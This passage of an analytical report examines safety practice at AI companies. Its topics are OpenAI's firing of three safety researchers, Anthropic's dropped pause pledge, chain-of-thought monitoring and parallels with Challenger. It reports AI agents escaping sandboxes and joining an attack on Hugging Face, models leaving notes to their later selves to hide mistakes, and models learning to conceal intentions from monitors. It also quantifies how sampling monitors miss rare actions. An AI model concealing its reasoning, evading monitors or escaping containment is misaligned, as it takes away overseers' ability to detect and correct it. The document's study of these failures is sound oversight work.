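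OpenAI suspected that the three researchers had leaked information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their chats with him had disappearing messages. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but does not specify the breach.

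The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything. The researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports the reasons they say the company gave for firing them. Korbak says he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, and Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told it was for opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access to the inbox, but it had not.

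The timing fits both accounts. People who work with outside investigators have more opportunities both to break confidentiality rules and to annoy their managers. Until OpenAI describes the breach or a court examines it, neither the dismissals nor the company's general denial is good evidence about whether it punished dissent. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI has not said whether it told the three researchers what the further breach was.

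The dismissals may make it harder for OpenAI to learn what its staff know, though they do not show hardening or deadline pressure. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. Staff could have this fear even if OpenAI was entirely right, because employees who do not know which rule their colleagues broke cannot be sure how to avoid breaking it. Korbak has asked AI companies for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help whether his account or OpenAI's is correct.

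The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It did not, and METR became one of the company's four outside assessors.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have also changed their safety doctrines. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outgrew its safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

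Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, suggest a way to tell whether a company that revises such a policy is learning or gradually accepting more danger. Its revisions should follow new information about safety if it is learning, and its competitors' actions if it is accepting more danger. By this test, Anthropic was responding to competition, since the new condition depends on its position in the race and not on anything it had found out about its models.

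But a rival's progress can also be evidence. The old pledge was useful only if one company's pause would make the world safer. If Anthropic paused and less careful companies did not, those companies might build the most advanced models. Google's refusal to release its chatbot had not kept such chatbots from the public for long. Anthropic's leaders could therefore have changed their minds about pausing alone without discounting any evidence about their models. Calling the change hardening would require showing that Anthropic's staff had brought the leaders such evidence and that the leaders had given it too little weight.

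But competition is not evidence that training a model without adequate safeguards has become less dangerous. The new condition also works badly as a general rule. If every company paused only when it had a significant lead, none would pause in a close race, when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest.

Accidents later pushed opinion the other way. After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September the heads of both companies endorsed "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced research so that safety work can keep up.

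### Relying on what models write down

OpenAI's other safety doctrine is that people can supervise an AI agent by reading its reasoning. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem in writing before answering. In a 2025 paper, Korbak, Balesni and co-authors from several AI companies argued that this written reasoning, or chain of thought, offers a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions" and that developers should preserve it.

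The breach strengthened the case for the doctrine. METR used the agents' written reasoning to work out why they had joined the attack, and OpenAI found that its monitors were good at flagging the relevant behaviour. This evidence led OpenAI to change its policy, though only after an accident. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models with tools, if they are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

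Researchers already knew of several weaknesses. In one training run, models left instructions for their later selves to conceal mistakes. OpenAI was monitoring 20 per cent of the samples and caught this six weeks later. A monitor that checks a random fifth of samples has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing a behaviour that occurs ten times, but an 80 per cent chance of missing one that occurs once, even though a single serious action may do great harm.

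Written reasoning can also mislead, as Anthropic found with the models that wrote they were in a simulation. Trying to correct it can make it more misleading. In a 2025 experiment that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, Baker and colleagues penalised models for writing down bad intentions, and the models learned to hide them and continued to misbehave.

Competition may now be weakening the doctrine just as OpenAI relies on it more. Over the summer, AI researchers discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the report "confused", but said he was worried about starting a race towards models that nobody could monitor. In August,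 Balesni had proposed that companies agree not to build such models. After dismissing him, OpenAI said it agreed that preserving readable reasoning needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

Suppose a monitor raises an alert in 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 5 per cent of safe ones. The absence of an alert is then 9.5 times as likely in a safe run as in a dangerous one (0.95 / 0.10). If the model writes less down and the monitor catches only 45 per cent of dangerous runs, the ratio falls to about 1.7 (0.95 / 0.55). The monitor would then raise fewer alerts, and staff who did not know it had become less sensitive could easily mistake this for an improvement.

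OpenAI says it has published tests of how well people can monitor its models, and such tests could produce evidence against the doctrine. The company would be holding to the doctrine despite its own evidence if the results got worse and it kept treating a lack of alerts as proof of safety. Nothing public shows that this has happened.

### How far the comparison with Challenger goes

Barkett and colleagues think that AI companies face the same conditions that preceded the loss of Challenger, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They identify four:

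- pressure to produce, which makes people who urge caution prove their case;
- false assurance from past success;
- a division of labour that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them;
- oversight that loses its independence, because companies write, apply and enforce their own rules.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on many of the same disasters. It describes how Boeing argued that a flight-control system was safe on the 737 MAX because a similar one had worked on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. An AI developer makes the same kind of mistake if it assumes a sandbox will contain a new model because it contained the old one.

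Two of the four conditions, pressure to produce and poor communication, fit the events at OpenAI well. The emails show the pressure, and the leaders who did not know about the message board resemble the NASA officials who had never heard that cold affected the seals. But both conditions can exist without the gradual acceptance that Vaughan called normalisation of deviance.

Lemieux and Abouzeid call normalisation "a hypothesis" because one episode at each company cannot show repeated acceptance, and the public record of decisions is too short to test the idea. There was some repetition at OpenAI, where tests continued or resumed after warnings in May, June and July. However, the decisions seem to have involved different people, and the leaders in July did not know what others had seen. NASA and Thiokol kept raising the amount of O-ring damage they would accept as the record of damage grew,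 but nobody appears to have done the same with escapes.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is consistent with drift but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. They also note that AI researchers discuss such dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. But nobody can measure how far a model has departed from safe behaviour as clearly as an engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away.

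In a further escape in September, one of OpenAI's models got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and the company paused the training of its most advanced models. The pause may suggest that OpenAI had not come to see escapes as normal, since it would otherwise have let the training continue. But NASA also stopped flying after Challenger. An organisation that becomes strict after a public disaster may still have been normalising risks before it, so the pause is better evidence of what OpenAI learned from July than of what it believed in June.

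### What outside investigators can see

OpenAI gave outsiders more information than most of the organisations in the military cases did, though it shared little in the first days. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report about a month later. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, released their own 91-page analysis the same day, after examining about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written.

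OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their analysis covers how the agents carried out the attack but not why staff had let the tests continue in May and June. OpenAI is reviewing those decisions itself. Similarly, a Challenger investigation limited to the week before the launch would have covered the cold weather and the teleconference, but missed the years in which NASA had accepted damaged seals.

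In a closer arrangement, tried out from 21 July to 11 August, the same two groups each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its public products, though the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

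AI companies have a real reason for such limits, because a competitor could profit from their designs. Anthropic announced in October that METR's staff would get "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools, but it too excluded the design of its models. A model's design helps determine how much of its reasoning people can read, so an outside group may be able to check whether the monitor works now without seeing planned design changes that could later make it useless.

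Sam Altman had promised similar access in September. In November OpenAI said its agreements with the four assessors met its commitments under an accord AI companies had signed at the White House. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but argues they fall short of what Altman promised.

Governments have limited power to demand more. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. California's reporting law defines incidents narrowly, and Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents they studied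 would fall outside it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and that 15 US states had already told the company to preserve its documents. Those documents may show what the team that noticed the escapes in May told its managers, and why the on-call staff let the test continue in June.
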